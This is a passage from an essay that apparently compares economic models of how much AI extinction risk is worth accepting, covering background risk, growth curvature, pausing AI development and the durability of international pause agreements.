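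### Models in which the baseline is perfectly safe

Economists have mostly asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that, without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, people die at a rate of 1% a year, and nothing threatens humanity as a whole. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-off risk at the start that everybody dies.

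The result depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures the wellbeing from consumption c as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where ū is a constant that makes life better than death. When the curvature γ is above 1, wellbeing can never exceed ū, however rich people become. He sets ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, roughly the figure for the United States ($250,000 against $40,000).

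If γ is close to 1, his planner accepts a risk of up to 35% in exchange for faster growth. At γ = 2 the limit is 4.9%, and at γ = 3 it is 1.9%. At γ = 3, even AI that made consumption infinite overnight would justify a risk of only 2.6%, because people who are already fairly rich have little left to gain.

Longer life is worth much more than extra consumption in this model. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit at γ = 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, so its value does not diminish as people get richer.

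A reduction in background risk is also measured in the same units, but Jones sets the background risk at zero. The table adds a background risk to his formula. This assumes that a successful AI would remove that risk.

| Curvature of wellbeing (γ) | No background risk, as Jones assumes | 9% a century | 50% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 38% | 54% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 6.4% | 28% |

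At γ = 2, Ord's estimate of background risk nearly doubles the AI risk worth taking, and Alexander's multiplies it by six. If greater wealth adds little to wellbeing, protection from other dangers makes up much more of AI's potential benefit. Models that appear to support caution about AI may therefore do so largely because they leave out everything else that could destroy humanity.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even more cautious result from a similar baseline. They compare AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people with a world that grows by 1.75% a year and faces no existential risk. If growth is 30% a year after a successful launch and the discount rate is 3%, a planner with a curvature of 1.5 accepts an extinction risk of at most about 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their table has a probability of 0.0028.) The limit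 is about 0.001% at a curvature of 2 and 45% at a curvature of 1. At 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

They say in a footnote that a small constant background risk would not change their results qualitatively as long as the planner discounts the future. That is reasonable if the background risk continues after AI arrives. If a successful AI would remove it, the tolerable risk from AI at a curvature of 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 3.3% with Ord's level of background risk, and to 19% with Alexander's. A planner who accepts a 3.3% risk is still cautious, but that is about twelve times the risk he would accept without the background risk.

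Discounting also hides the baseline's largest effect. Jones's planner in effect discounts the future by 2% a year, a rate that includes deaths, so wellbeing a century from now counts for about an eighth as much as wellbeing today. Suppose that rate approaches zero, so that the far future gets full weight. If the baseline is safe and AI doesn't lower mortality, the acceptable risk also approaches zero, because any launch endangers an endless future. But if the baseline has even a tiny constant risk that only AI can remove, the acceptable risk approaches 100%, because every future without AI is finite.

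### Models in which standing still is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which "stagnation is perfectly safe". Nuclear weapons already exist, and people who stopped inventing would still have them. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. The total risk X and the chance of surviving forever are

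X = ∫ δ(A) dt, and survival = e^(−X).

Each level of technology adds to the total risk in proportion to its yearly risk and the time people spend at that level. Suppose humanity has to pass through a period with a risk of 0.5% a year. If the period lasts a hundred years, the chance of surviving it is 61%. If technology develops twice as fast and the period lasts fifty years, the chance is 78%. Yearly risk may rise sooner with faster development, but the dangerous period is shorter. If technology stops for good during this period, the yearly risk stays constant and the chance of survival falls toward zero over time.

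Wealth is another reason for speed, as in Aschenbrenner's "time of perils". In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's fuller model, richer people spend more on safety because they lose less by giving up a little consumption and have more to protect. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, an article about his original 2020 model, Aschenbrenner concluded that stagnation is the risk and that growth leads to safety.

This is a good argument against freezing all technology, but a weaker one against halting AI alone, because medicine, detectors for new diseases and better defences could still advance. The 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper is about speeding up every sector equally, whereas a ban on superintelligence would affect sectors very unequally. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* explains the case for acceleration, but also suggests that several years of steering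 research towards safer technologies could be quite valuable. Halting AI would have the effect Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn of only if it also slowed most other useful research.

Their favourable result also depends on where the risk comes from. If people face danger only while they develop something new, hurrying does not reduce the number of dangerous steps. Faster development then has no direct effect on the total risk if each step is equally dangerous at any speed, and it can increase the risk if running experiments simultaneously is more dangerous than running them in sequence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of speed is ambiguous for this kind of development risk. Their example is building an AI with an unknown but immediate effect, which is the kind of step that worries the pessimists.

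Faster technological progress can also raise the total risk instead of lowering it if safety policy doesn't respond to it, as when governments regulate on a fixed timetable. In one of their examples, the yearly risk is A × x, where A is the level of technology and policy lowers x to 1/(1+t)² after t years, however fast technology advances. If A grows as the square root of 1+t, the total risk is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If A grows as (1+t)^1.5, the total risk is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

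Aschenbrenner concedes in his original paper that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy adds a lot of risk and safety research has rapidly diminishing returns. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of his work, objected that rich countries may keep building dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. If rivalry is the main source of background risk, neither wealth nor patience removes it, and the expected fall in risk is less credible.

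### Whether waiting makes AI safer

Every argument for delay depends on p falling during the wait. If p stayed at 95%, a later attempt would be as dangerous as one today, and humanity would have run the background risk in the meantime without making AI any safer. The best choice would then be either to build AI now or never to build it, and even a convinced pessimist would have to consider how good the baseline is in the long run.

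Jones leaves delay out of his model, though he notes that it may be best to wait while safety work can still lower the risk. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow pauses. Houlden corrected the results in August 2025, after finding that the code had stopped at a local optimum instead of searching for the best one overall. In the corrected results, pausing is optimal in some cases where the original results had no pause.

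In the newest model, the central unknown is the benefit of waiting. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a company that can use its computing power to serve customers, build more capable AI or do safety research. The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the company takes eighteen months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of losing control.

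Gan asks whether a regulator could cap the monthly risk at about 1% and also limit the delay to twelve months, so that a rival does not catch up. Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. In the scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes into safety, so the halvings would take about seventeen months in total. The whole development can last at most thirty months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could satisfy both limits.

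One policy is to do the safety research first and then repeat the original development path, using spare computing power for more safety work. Gan calculates that this leaves an 8% risk even at the lowest productivity for which the policy works. If a year's delay could cut the risk from 75% to 8%, the baseline would hardly matter, since a year of background risk at Alexander's rate adds only 0.7%. But Gan's inputs are judgements, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

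Existing AI can also make waiting dangerous. Gan separates the risk of each advance from the risk of keeping a given model in use. A pause stops the first, but the second continues every month until safety research reduces it. The background risk during a halt that left powerful models running would therefore be higher than the non-AI estimates.

The models differ as much in their baselines as in their conclusions:

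| Model | Other dangers without advanced AI | Does waiting make AI safer? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Constant yearly risk | Yes, at an assumed rate | Launch when safety gains no longer exceed background risk |
| Jones | None | Left out | Acceptable risk of 1.9% to 35% for 10% growth |
| Growiec and Prettner | None | Left out | Acceptable risk from about 0.001% to nearly 100% for 30% growth |
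| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Risk from existing technology | Depends on policy and on the kind of risk | Some growth usually minimises total risk |
| Gan | None; his risks come from AI | Yes, at an unknown rate | A short delay can work if safety research is productive enough |

### If the pause fails or the background risk changes

A pause might collapse and leave AI more dangerous than before. Let f be the chance of this and p(F) the transition risk afterwards. If the collapse comes at the end of the wait, waiting is better when

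e^(−hT) × [(1 − f) × (1 − p(T)) + f × (1 − p(F))] > 1 − p.

Suppose a successful ten-year pause would cut the risk from 20% to 7%, while a failed one would raise it to 40%. The pause is worth trying if its chance of failure is below about 37% at the lower background risk, or 22% at the higher one. Now suppose a pessimist thinks success would cut the risk from 95% to 35% and failure would raise it to 99%. On those estimates, the pause is worth trying even with a 93% chance of failure, because failure would add only four percentage points to the risk.

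*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives some reasons to expect failure. If the leading country slows down while a rival races, some rules that make the leader's own AI safer raise the risk for the world, because the rival catches up when both have very capable systems. A joint pause avoids this, but it weakens with time because computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can reach the level where development stopped, and the less time the other country has to respond.

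In his main example, the rival starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch up with a leader that stopped, but fewer than six after a two-year pause. Until about month 19, both countries gain enough from cooperation to pay for the monitoring it requires. If both also do safety research that the other can verify, the agreement can last until month 25. Without that research, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from month 19 to month 32. These figures are illustrative, but they are far short of the thirty years Soares hopes for. They suggest that a long halt would have to limit the growth of computing power as well as its use.

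None of the growth models includes the possibility that enforcing a halt starts a war. Suppose enforcement has a 5% chance of starting a war that ends civilisation, on top of a background risk of 9% a century. To break even, a ten-year wait would then have to cut transition risk from 20% to 15%, rather than to the 19% needed without the risk of war. If transition risk started at 95%, the wait would only have to cut it to about 94.7%.

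People can also lower the background risk while they wait. Halving Alexander's yearly rate would lengthen the best delay from 11 years to 18 for someone who starts at a 20% transition risk, and would cut the risk at launch from 6.5% to 3.4%. Better vaccines, stricter controls on synthetic DNA and fewer nuclear weapons on alert would therefore make the wait less dangerous and give AI safety researchers more time.
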